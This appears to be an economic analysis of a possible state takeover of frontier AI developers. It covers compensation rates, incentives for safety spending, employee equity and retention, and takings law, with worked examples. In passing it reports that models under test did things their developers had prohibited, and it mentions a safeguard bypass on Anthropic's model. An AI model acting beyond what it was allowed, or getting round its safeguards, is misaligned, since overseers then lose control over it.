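The state could restore the incentive by deducting expected liabilities from the compensation. If the developer in the first example had not run its tests, a valuer would take $12 million off the compensation. The owners would then bear the $12 million loss whether or not the state took over, so they would pay for the tests.

The price doesn't have to be perfect. Let m be the share of a safety improvement that reaches the owners through a higher price. For every dollar of loss that the spending avoids, they gain

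1 − p + pm,

which is the formula from the investment model with m in place of the compensation rate a. With a 30% takeover risk, the owners pay for the tests if m is at least 44%. A high compensation rate does not guarantee this. A state that paid full value according to last year's share price would have a high a, but this year's safety work would not affect the payment at all.

Market prices may not reflect safety well either. The research group SaferAI lowered its grade for Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 commentary. Anthropic's valuation kept rising. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward safety they can see, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands, but can't reward restraint in training. Revenue growth could have hidden a penalty for the lower grades.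 But if the argument is right, compensation at market value would mostly reward the safety that customers can see.

A valuer could count an AI firm's safety liabilities directly, as Britain told its valuer to do for British Steel, but an AI model is much harder to inspect than a contaminated site. A state that is paying compensation also has a reason to exaggerate the danger. If it deducted the same large sum from every developer's compensation, it would pay less without giving any of them a reason to be safer.

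A contract signed before a takeover might not encourage more safety work. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) studies investments that directly benefit the other party, such as a supplier's work to make its product better for the buyer. Safety work before a takeover is partly like this. Suppose that work costing $10 million is worth $30 million to the state as future owner and nothing to the developer. If the state and the developer bargain at the takeover and split the gain evenly, the developer gets $15 million and does the work. If they have already agreed a fixed price for the firm, the developer gets nothing extra and doesn't do the work. A more complex contract could impose penalties on both sides unless they reported the quality of the work honestly, but they would rather renegotiate than pay the penalties. Che and Hausch conclude that if the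 parties can't rule out renegotiation, they do no better with a contract than by bargaining afterwards.

That result is for an extreme case. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, found that contracts are generally valuable in a similar setting once bargaining has costs. A developer also gains from its safety work as long as it remains in business. But an even split is optimistic for a firm whose buyer can force it to sell.

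Repaying what a firm spent on safety may work better than paying for the result. *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (Che and Chung, 1999) compares rules for compensating a party when the other breaks a contract. In its analysis, compensating for lost profits led to no investment for the other side's benefit, while repaying money already spent led to the efficient amount if the parties could renegotiate. In the first example, a developer that would get its $10 million back after a takeover expects the tests to cost it $7 million and save it $8.4 million, so it runs them. The state would need to check which spending counted, because a developer would have an incentive to label ordinary product work as safety.

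*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines services whose quality can't be fully specified in a contract. A private prison company that hires cheaper guards keeps the savings, and the government gets a more dangerous prison without a breach of contract. The company therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs. It also has some reason to improve quality, because it can bargain for a share of the gain. Suppose an improvement takes $10 million of effort and is worth $24 million to the public. A contractor who gets half, or $12 million, will make the improvement. A public employee may get only $6 million, because the government can hire someone else to carry out part of the idea, and so won't make it.

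A developer waiting for a takeover has the same reason to cut corners as a contractor, and less time to profit from improvements. After the takeover, its staff would have less reason either to cut corners or to invent better safety methods. In this model, the case for public provision is strongest where cutting costs does the most damage to quality that contracts can't specify. Alignment, the work of making an AI model's behaviour match human intentions, fits that description. But private owners don't always skimp on safety. The economist Catherine Hausman studied American nuclear reactors that regulated utilities sold to companies competing in electricity markets, and found that safety did not get worse and improved on some measures. An unplanned shutdown costs a competitive plant a lot of revenue, so in that case the owner's interest matched the public's.

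### Maintenance before a handover

Private companies often run public infrastructure under contracts that end on a known date, when the state gets the assets back. Most of the evidence on how they behave comes from auditors and contract terms rather than careful comparisons. Under Britain's private finance contracts, companies build and maintain schools, hospitals and roads. In 2020 the National Audit Office warned that investors in these contracts could increase their returns by limiting maintenance in the final years.

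Suppose resurfacing a road costs $10 million and saves $1.2 million a year for ten years. An operator with five years left on its contract gets only $6 million of the benefit, so it won't do the work unless the contract requires it. Seven years before a French motorway contract ends, the state therefore draws up a maintenance and renewal programme for the last five years. French towns have fought with private water operators over money the operators had collected to renew equipment but had not spent when the contract ended.

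When Britain privatized its railways in the 1990s, it gave the trains to separate leasing companies, partly because operators with contracts of about seven years had little reason to buy trains that last for thirty. An AI developer can't separate safety from the rest of its business as easily, since the people who train a model also determine much of how it behaves. Inspection is also harder, because an engineer can measure the wear on a road, but a model may behave well in tests and badly later. The date of a state takeover is also uncertain, so the state could not schedule a final programme of safety work unless it announced the takeover well in advance.

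### Banks that expect a rescue

Banks are the best-studied case of firms that take risks because they expect the state to bear some of the losses. Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter studied German banks from 1995 to 2006, using regional politics to predict which banks could expect a rescue. They argued that politics affected the riskiness of a bank's business only by changing its chance of rescue. A large rise in the expectation of rescue (two standard deviations) increased a bank's probability of getting into official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

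Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler found that after Germany agreed in 2001 to end state guarantees for its savings banks, those banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. German banks that had never had the guarantee made no such change, so the general state of the economy is unlikely to explain the result.

Both studies are about rescues, which can leave a bank's owners with part of their stake. Owners who expected to lose their whole stake after an accident would have more reason to be careful. Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati showed in a 2003 model that a promise of rescue can even reduce risk-taking, if it makes the bank more valuable and so gives its owners more to protect. The bank evidence applies best to an AI developer's lenders. Lenders who expect the state to honour the developer's debts, as it did those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, have little reason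 to ask how safe its models are.

### Spending more to keep the state away

If a major accident could lead to a takeover, owners have an extra reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, a major accident would have a 30% chance of leading to a takeover, and the state would pay 40% of the firm's value. A major accident would then cost the owners an expected $180 billion, on top of any damages. A measure that lowered the chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth an extra $180 million to them.

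If one developer's accident would lead the state to take over the whole industry, every developer also has a reason to make its rivals safer. American nuclear utilities reached this conclusion after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Within the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and shares the grades with the other utilities' chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about it *Hostages of Each Other*. However, a federal regulator with the power to close plants backed the institute, so fear of losing public support was not the utilities' only motive.

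A law could create a similar incentive. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, safety work would earn a developer permission to sell its next model, benefiting its owners within months. A takeover threat that depended only on capability would give owners no such reason to spend on safety, because making a model safer would not lower the risk of a takeover.

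Owners can also lower the chance of a takeover by hiding problems. Suppose that reporting a near miss would raise the chance of a takeover by five percentage points. For the owners of the $1 trillion developer, reporting it would then mean an expected loss of $30 billion. If a developer that hid the near miss had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $300 billion to make reporting cheaper than hiding it. The executives might still report it, because they could go to prison or an employee might reveal it. But the more a takeover would cost the owners, the stronger their incentive to hide evidence that might lead to one.

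The June 2026 export order may have taught developers this lesson. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the order came after Amazon's chief executive took the White House a report of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model. Anthropic regained permission to sell its models after it took steps to meet officials' concerns, so the order also rewarded safety work. A developer could respond by building better safeguards, discouraging outsiders from looking for weaknesses, or both.

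Some rules in other fields are meant to protect those who report problems. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court let military contractors escape some liability for designs that the government had approved, but only if they had warned it of the dangers they knew about. The Court added that condition because contractors might otherwise have kept quiet. Neither rule gives a firm a reason to look for dangers it doesn't yet know about, which is much of what AI safety testing does.

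Thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any risk report the law required, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and kept a separate one of its own. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to do this. According to thezvi, they have not given the evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

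### What developers said in late 2026

The two leading American developers reported giving more priority to safety in late 2026. On 30 November OpenAI said that its September decision to stop training and testing its strongest models, so that it could work on safety and security, had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

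On the same day, Anthropic announced it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Many of those already moved had worked on training models or running them for customers. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and would try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

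These are the companies' own accounts, and they describe staff moves and a delay rather than a safety budget. The pause was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would use the time for later stages of the same models. Outsiders can't yet rule that out. Moving staff is harder to fake than a pause, because the employees would know.

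None of the stated reasons links these changes to an expected takeover. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down so that work on preventing risks could catch up. In November he said that the delay was not a response to any incident. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* justifies limits on superintelligence by the need to preserve human control. But companies may have unpublished motives, and a firm that feared nationalization might not want to tell its shareholders.

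The two companies' policy proposals don't settle the question either. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts OpenAI's plan, which relies on agreement between developers and gives governments no specific role, with the testing law that Amodei wants. A firm trying to keep the state out would be expected to propose something like OpenAI's plan. Amodei's law would give the state more power over Anthropic, but a firm might accept strict testing if it thought the alternative was nationalization.

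The shift to safety could have simpler explanations. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had prohibited, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Those incidents gave the companies good reason to spend more on safety even if they expected no change of owner. The delay to Anthropic's next model doesn't seem to have alarmed investors, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but they had traded for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons.

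Anthropic's one clear retreat on safety this year also came during a clash with the government. On 24 February, the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new safety policy without its earlier commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind. But the company must have written the policy before their meeting. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed the change to competition, saying it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead.

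## Would employees stay?

A state that takes over an AI developer can acquire its shares, computers and model weights, but it can't stop the staff from resigning. It would need many of them to build the next model. Employees who expect a takeover can ask for more pay or move to a rival before it happens, and job candidates who expect one can turn down offers.

### How AI developers pay their staff

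AI developers pay employees in salary and equity. A stock option gives the employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of shares at a later date. Both usually vest over about four years, so employees earn them in instalments and lose the unvested part if they leave. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, relaying Fortune, puts base salaries for Anthropic's staff software engineers, a senior grade, at $350,000 to $850,000. It also reports that the company's prospectus describes competition for qualified employees as exceptionally intense.

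Employees' equity is worth far more than these salaries. At the listing price of $83, the shares behind Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Holdings vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and 2,800 hold more than $10 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

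Before the listing, employees could sell their shares mainly through sales the company arranged, often called tender offers. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it completed a larger offer of about $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Anyone who sold then no longer had to worry about a takeover, but missed a rise to more than three times that price by November.

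*An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The prospectus allows them to sell a further 35% after the company publishes its 2026 annual results, according to IBTimes UK, though Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says this happens after the first quarterly results. After that, most employees will have to set the number of shares, price and date of a sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before selling.

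### What a takeover hazard does to a grant

Suppose an employee receives shares worth $1 million that vest in four equal yearly parts. The takeover hazard is 10% a year, and a takeover would halve the value of any shares that have not yet vested. With h as the hazard and a as the share of value that survives a takeover, a part that vests after t years is worth on average

a + (1 − a)(1 − h)^t

of its face value.

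| Part vests after | Chance of no takeover by then | Average value of a $250,000 part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | $237,500 |
| 2 years | 81% | $226,000 |
| 3 years | 73% | $216,000 |
| 4 years | 66% | $207,000 |

The whole grant is worth about $887,000, or 11% less than without the threat. The firm would have to grant about 13% more shares to make up the difference. An employee with nearly all their savings in the company would probably want more than that, because they can't spread the risk as an outside investor can.

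The example assumes the employee sells each part as soon as it vests. If they couldn't sell anything until the end of the fourth year, the grant would be worth only $828,000 and the firm would have to offer 21% more. A stock market listing therefore reduces the extra pay the firm must offer because of a takeover threat. Anthropic's 60-day wait lowers the value of a sale by only a little, less than 1% at this hazard.

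Recently granted options are riskier than shares. If the state paid $41.50 for a share that had traded at $83, an option to buy at $83 would be worthless. Anthropic's older options would lose only a little more than half their value, because their average purchase price is $2.91.

Anthropic could probably afford the extra pay. At the end of June it had yet to record $23.7 billion of accounting cost for restricted stock units, spread over an average of about 2.1 years. Raising that by 13% would add about $3 billion, roughly a third of what the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

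### Which employees have the most to lose by leaving?

Using the prospectus, Weinberg estimates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that someone given options on $1 million of stock in 2024 now has, on average, a stake worth about $66 million, including the unvested part. If half of that were unvested and a takeover halved its value, the employee would still give up $16.5 million by resigning, which few rivals would match. Someone who joined at the listing price with a $1 million grant would have only $500,000 left after the same fall, spread over up to four years, and a rival could easily offer more.

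Large unvested gains seem to have kept people at Anthropic. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports that Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that very few had left, because they knew how much it would cost them. But he was describing years in which the company's value kept rising. A takeover at a low price would end that growth and remove much of the reason to stay.

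Vested wealth makes it easier for employees to leave. By 30 September, about $73 billion of the $119 billion of paper gains on Anthropic's options had vested, and employees can keep those gains if they resign. An engineer with $10 million in the bank can afford to leave on principle or to stop working. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the prospect of departures on the day of the listing, when no takeover was expected.

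### What money doesn't cover

Some employees would object to what the state did with the models. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen reportedly resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting its limits on military use. Employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, so the dozen or so resignations at Google are a better guide to how many would leave.

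Anthropic may be especially exposed to departures because it selects people for their commitment to its mission. Axios reported that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to the Free Press Journal. These employees may worry less about the price the state pays and more about who decides how Claude is used. They don't all avoid the military, though. When Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official, spent three months at the company in 2024, young colleagues asked him many questions about national security, Weinberg reports. Some employees might even prefer a public owner if they thought commercial competition was making AI dangerous.

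Security rules could remove people who wanted to stay. The American government generally gives security clearances only to citizens, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. If the state moved frontier research into classified facilities, it would lose its foreign researchers at once, and many Americans would have to wait for clearance. The June export directive briefly had a similar effect on Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's prospectus also lists visa decisions that could affect staff as a political risk, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays a Politico report.

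Researchers in classified work can't publish freely, which makes it harder for them to build a reputation and find their next job. If the state made AI researchers ordinary civil servants, most could earn no more than a little under $200,000 a year, well below the bottom of Anthropic's range for staff engineers.

### What happened after other takeovers

The closest evidence on skilled technical staff comes from private acquisitions. J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar, used US Census data to follow the employees of start-ups bought by larger companies. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that 33% of them left in the first year, compared with 12% of ordinary hires with similar skills and experience. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) attributes the gap to the fact that ordinary hires chose their employer, while most acquired employees had no say in the sale.

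Employees of a nationalized developer wouldn't have chosen their new employer either. At Kim's rates, about 1,750 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff would leave in the first year instead of about 640. The figure could be lower, because a state might leave the company's offices, teams and managers alone, whereas a corporate buyer often merges a start-up into its own operations. *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) lists forced integration, relocation and founders' departures as important influences on whether people stay. The figure could also be higher, since a government differs more from a start-up than another technology company does.

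Kim also found that many who leave start new companies, which sometimes compete with the buyer. One of his examples is Zoom, whose founder, Eric Yuan, had worked at the video-meeting company WebEx, which Cisco bought in 2007, and left Cisco in 2011. A state that took over one developer could likewise end up competing with the developer's former staff, particularly in California, where courts generally don't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

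During the rescue of American banks in 2008 and 2009, Congress restricted bonuses for the highest earners at banks that held rescue money. Ten large banks repaid $68 billion in June 2009, which freed them from the limits. The Treasury appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to set top executives' pay at the seven companies that had received the most help. In October 2009 he cut the executives' cash pay by about 90% on average. More than 80% of them were still at their companies the following March.

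That retention rate probably understates the harm. Some of the best-paid people had left before Feinberg ruled, and few banks were hiring during the financial crisis. Citigroup also lost its energy-trading unit, Phibro, which owed its star trader, Andrew Hall, about $100 million. Paying him was politically impossible for a bank that was then about one-third state-owned, so Citigroup sold the unit to Occidental Petroleum that October. AI researchers have many possible employers, so their position is closer to Hall's than to an ordinary bank executive's.

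The record of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that an organization can keep operating for years after the state takes control. Freddie Mac's new chief executive resigned after six months, but Fannie Mae's workforce grew from about 5,800 in 2008 to more than 8,000 in 2023. The companies paid their executives in cash because shares were no longer a useful form of pay, partly because the state held warrants over almost 80% of them. In 2015 Congress capped the chief executives' pay at $600,000. The inspector general of the companies' regulator later criticized the regulator for letting both companies hand some of the chief executive's duties to a better-paid president. Their work was mostly established mortgage business, which replacement staff can keep running more easily than they can sustain frontier research.

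### Pay terms that could keep staff

Employers often promise that unvested shares will vest early if control of the company changes, so that a new owner can't cancel them. If the state could cancel all unvested shares, the $1 million grant in the example would be worth $774,000, and the firm would have to offer 29% more to make up the difference. Early vesting also gives staff less reason to leave before a takeover, but afterwards they no longer have unvested shares as a reason to stay.

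Suppose an engineer has unvested shares worth $2 million, due to vest in two years. The state takes over and pays half the market price for shares. A rival offers the engineer $800,000 more over those two years than the state-owned company would pay in salary.

| Terms agreed before the takeover | Paid at once | Lost by leaving | Engineer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares keep vesting, at the state's price | Nothing | $1 million | Stays |
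| Shares vest early, at the state's price | $1 million | Nothing | Leaves |
| Early vesting, plus a $1 million bonus after two years | $1 million | $1 million | Stays |
| Cash at the old market price, on the old schedule | Nothing | $2 million | Stays |

The engineer would stay under the original schedule but would have borne half the loss, so staff would have asked for a larger grant at the start. Early vesting doesn't recover that loss, because it pays the engineer sooner but at the same price. Converting the shares into cash at the old market price does recover it, and still gives the engineer a reason to stay. A contract could also make the money due immediately if the new owner dismisses the employee or cuts their pay. It could do the same for employees who fail to get a clearance, who would otherwise lose their money because of a rule they can't control.

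A fixed price for employees' shares soon becomes outdated. A price set at Anthropic's April offer would have given staff only 31% of the November listing price. An average of the market price over the previous few months would follow the company's growth, though a long-running takeover threat would already have lowered that average.

Whether a state takeover would trigger these clauses depends on their wording. Many plans define a change of control as one person or group acquiring more than half of the votes. Companies often borrow terms from the Securities Exchange Act, which counts a government as a person, so a state purchase of most of the voting shares would probably qualify. An order to supply a model or a seizure of its weights would not, even if it ruined the value of the shares, because the votes would not change hands.

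Porcaro describes a case in between, in which the state seizes only the two special shares that control Anthropic, one held by its founders and the other by a trust that will appoint most of the board. Ordinary shares would continue to vest and trade, so employees would get no payout and would bear any fall in the price. He thinks engineers might flee. Employees would also have some influence, because they hold special voting shares, and thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust only with the employees' support. A state that seized only the founders' share might therefore need the employees' votes to overrule the trust.

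Retention bonuses don't require a definition of a takeover, since the new owner can offer them afterwards, but governments find them hard to defend. In March 2009, after the US government had rescued the insurer AIG and taken a stake of almost 80%, AIG paid $165 million in retention bonuses to the unit whose losses had nearly destroyed it. The House of Representatives voted 328–93 to tax such bonuses at 90%. The tax never became law, but some employees gave the money back under public pressure. Bonuses for AI staff would have to be far larger, since 10% of Anthropic's employee equity at the listing price is about $23 billion. A developer could put the money into an independent trust before any takeover, so employees would not depend on a later government's promise.

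The state can also cancel exit payments if it has the legal power. After taking control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, their regulator refused to let them pay severance to the two chief executives it had replaced, using a law that Congress had passed less than two months earlier. Employees of an AI developer would have to consider that Congress might pass a similar law covering their own exit payments.

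A contractor-run laboratory would keep the staff off the government payroll. The American government owns Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, but the University of California employed its scientists from 1943 until 2006, and a private consortium employs them now. Their pay is therefore not bound by the civil service scale, but for 2024 the government reimbursed its contractors for at most $646,000 per employee, with possible exceptions for scientists and engineers. A developer that ran its own models for the state under such a contract could keep its teams and managers together, but its shares would be worth much less if it earned only a management fee.

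Los Alamos struggled to keep people when they could go elsewhere. Most of its leading scientists left within about a year of the war's end, many of them for universities. It later recruited people who knew they were joining a weapons laboratory and could do that work in few other places. Employees of an AI developer joined a private company, and as long as rivals remain private, they can do similar work there for shares that still grow in value. If the government took over every American developer at once, most of those private jobs in the United States would disappear, but employees could still move abroad or retire.

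## Does full compensation solve the problem or cause overinvestment?

If the state promised to pay owners the full value of whatever it took, they would have little financial reason to invest less or take money out early, but they might invest too much. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) showed in *The Taking of Land* that if an owner's choices don't affect the chance of a taking, full compensation is inefficient and paying nothing is efficient. For example, if someone builds a house where the state may later put a road, and expects the state to pay its full price, they have no reason to build a cheaper one, even though the state would demolish either. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people insured against a loss have less reason to avoid it.

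In the square-root example, an investment of I billion dollars creates a project worth 20√I billion dollars, and there is a 30% chance of a takeover. If the project is useless to the state, society gets its value only 70% of the time, so the best investment is $49 billion, which brings an average net gain of $49 billion. Owners who expect full compensation invest $100 billion, and the net gain falls to $40 billion. The compensation doesn't make up for this loss, because it only moves money from taxpayers to owners.

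Suppose the project is worth as much to the state as to its owners, as the earlier calculation assumed. Full compensation then leads to the best investment, $100 billion, and paying no compensation lowers the net gain from $100 billion to $91 billion. Choosing the wrong rule costs society $9 billion in either case.

Most projects would keep part of their value after a takeover. If b is that part and p is the risk of takeover, the best investment is 100 × (1 − p + pb)², while the owners invest 100 × (1 − p + pa)², where a is the compensation rate. The two are equal when a = b, so the state should pay owners what the project would be worth under state control. At a 30% risk, any other rate costs society 9(a − b)² billion dollars. If half of the value survives, paying nothing and paying in full each cost $2.25 billion. Full compensation is better than none only if more than half survives.

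### What would a developer be worth in state hands?

Some of a developer's assets would keep most of their value. The state could go on using the data centres and chips, or rent them to other companies. It could also run the models. The armed forces might value a model more than its customers do, in which case b would be above 1 and even full compensation would leave investment too low.

Other parts of the firm's value would probably disappear after a takeover. Foreign customers might not want to send their data to the American government. The next model would depend on staff who might leave. A state that took over a developer to stop a dangerous model would not run the model, so the money spent on training it would be wasted.

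The right rate therefore depends partly on why the state takes over, which a developer can't know when it invests. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept operating for years under state control, and a developer that kept its managers and customers might do so too. But investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion mainly because of models it has yet to build, so a hostile takeover could easily destroy more than half of its value. In that case, full compensation would encourage too much investment, at least in models. The case for full compensation is stronger for data centres, and the state could pay a higher rate for them if a valuer could separate their value from that of the models.

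A capability trigger can greatly increase the loss from setting the wrong compensation rate. Suppose the 30% takeover risk applies only to firms that invest $80 billion or more, and the project would lose half its value in the state's hands. Society does best if the firm stops just short of the threshold, for a net gain of about $99 billion. With full compensation, the firm invests $100 billion, and the average net gain is only $70 billion. But if the threshold were $10 billion, a firm that expected no compensation would stop just short of it, for a net gain of only $53 billion, while full compensation would still yield an average of $70 billion. These figures leave out any danger from the model itself.

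### Compensation that doesn't reward extra spending

Owners overinvest because each extra dollar of value raises the compensation, so a fixed payment would avoid the problem. Suppose the project is useless to the state, and the state promises to pay $140 billion if it takes over, whatever the firm invests. That is what the project would be worth if the firm invested the efficient $49 billion. The firm gains $91 billion on average if it invests $49 billion, but only $82 billion if it invests $100 billion. The owners therefore choose $49 billion, and they lose nothing in a takeover.

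Setting the payment, though, requires knowing how much the firm should have invested. For AI developers, that amount depends on how quickly returns to investment diminish, which nobody knows well. The economist Ed Nosal proposed a simpler formula that pays each owner the average market value of all properties. If the state used the average of five developers, an extra dollar of value at one firm would raise its compensation by only 20 cents, and the firm in the example would invest about $58 billion. But the average would overpay the weakest developer and underpay the strongest, which is the one the state is most likely to want.

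Another proposal, in *Not Just Compensation*, is to deny compensation to owners who overdevelop their property. Owners would state the property's value themselves, and that figure would determine both their payment and whether they had built too much. To apply this to an AI developer, a court would have to decide whether a training run had been too large, with little experience to go on.

Hermalin (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Takings*, found that a fully efficient rule bases compensation on what society gains from the taking, which is the reasoning behind a = b. The state can pay the owners that gain, or it can pay nothing but let them keep the firm if they pay the state the same amount. Suppose the state uses the second option and a firm is worth $140 billion to its owners. They will pay to keep it if taking it would be worth $100 billion to the public, but give it up if taking it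 would be worth $200 billion, so the firm goes to whoever values it more.

Both versions rely on the state to report its gain honestly. A state that had to pay would understate the gain, while one that collected the money could claim a gain of $139 billion and leave the owners with almost nothing, which would recreate the hold-up problem. Outsiders would find it hard to check a claim about an AI model's military value because much of the evidence would be secret.

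Miceli and Segerson (1994), in *Regulatory Takings*, proposed that the state pay full compensation only when a taking is inefficient. Under this rule, a state that would gain $100 billion from taking a $140 billion firm would have to pay $140 billion, so it leaves the firm alone. A state that would gain $200 billion takes the firm and pays nothing. Owners who expect only efficient takings then invest the efficient amount, provided their investment is useless to the state. If the state keeps using the project, they invest too little, as they would under any rule that paid them nothing.

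The proposal is close to how American courts treat regulation, since they usually refuse compensation when a rule prevents more harm than it causes. But in a dispute over an AI developer, a judge would have to compare the public benefit of a takeover with the firm's value. The appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's judgement about Anthropic in September, so judges might well accept a similar claim about a takeover, and the state would then seldom have to pay.

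### What if taking were free?

So far we have assumed that the state takes over with a fixed probability or only when society gains. But a state that pays nothing may take far too much, because officials count what they gain and ignore what the owners lose. In *A constitutional choice model of compensation for takings*, Fischel and Shapiro (1989) considered a government that serves the majority, whose property it isn't taking. They found that partial compensation was best because it restrained the government without fully insuring owners.

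The table gives an example. There is a 30% chance that the state finds a use for the developer's computers and staff, and the use is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $400 billion. The state takes over if the use is worth more than the compensation, and the developer's own project is then lost. The developer assumes that its spending doesn't affect the state's decision.

| Compensation | Firm invests | Chance of a takeover | Society's average net gain |
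|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $49 billion | 30% | $109.0 billion |
| 50% of the project's value | $78 billion | 23% | $114.4 billion |
| 80% | $93 billion | 18% | $115.4 billion |
| 100% | $100 billion | 15% | $115.0 billion |
| A fixed $165 billion | $68 billion | 18% | $117.6 billion |

Paying 80% compensation is slightly better than paying in full, but paying nothing is much worse than either. The fixed payment does best because it restrains both the firm and the state, though it again requires knowledge that is unavailable. The figures depend on what the state might gain from a takeover, but they suggest that a country worried about careless takeovers should accept some overinvestment.

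Compensation restrains officials only if they care about the cost. Serkin (2006) argues that it restrains local governments most, because they depend on property taxes and answer to homeowners. At higher levels of government, interest groups can win a measure they want and spread its cost over all taxpayers. An AI takeover would be a federal decision, so by this argument the restraint would be weak. But Anthropic's market value after its listing was about a quarter of annual federal revenue, and Congress and bond investors would notice a bill of that size.

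Compensation might also limit corruption. *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation* argues that mandatory payment reduces what politicians can gain from takings. An official who can take a developer's shares for nothing can give them to political allies or accept favours for leaving the firm alone. If the state has to pay the market price, officials have much less to give away.

Paying for takeovers but not for other measures could lead the state to choose a more wasteful measure. Suppose officials think a $140 billion developer is dangerous. They could buy it and run it under tighter controls, which would preserve $100 billion of its value, or ban its sales, which would preserve none. The ban wastes $100 billion more but costs the state's budget nothing. In a later review with the same title, Miceli and Segerson (2011) argue that seizures and regulations differ economically only in degree.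 One reason to pay for seizures but not for most regulations is that a rule such as zoning benefits the same neighbours it burdens. This reason doesn't fit the June export order well, because the order applied to two models from one company.

### Who should pay for the compensation?

Miceli (2007) argues in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* that the compensation rate doesn't affect investment once the model includes the taxes that pay for compensation. If developers had to fund full compensation through a tax on their value, a 30% takeover risk would require a tax of 30% of each firm's value. The firm would keep 70 cents of every extra dollar of value whether or not the state took over, so it would invest $49 billion, the same as with no compensation and no tax.

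Private insurance would have the same effect if the premium rose with the firm's value. *Uncompensated Takings* describes scholars who want owners to buy such insurance instead of relying on the state. It would make owners account for the chance that an investment will be wasted, but it would also discourage investment that the state could keep using after a takeover. Such insurance is rarely available even for land, and no private insurer could cover the loss of a company worth $1.3 trillion.

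If taxpayers in general pay the compensation, the tax does some harm by discouraging work and investment. In the example with full compensation, the state pays an average of $60 billion (30% of $200 billion). If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 15 cents, the harm comes to $9 billion, as much as society loses from underinvestment when owners get nothing and the state can use the whole project. Many estimates for the United States are higher than 15 cents. The best argument for full compensation may therefore be that it deters bad takeovers, rather than that it encourages investment.

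### What counts as full compensation?

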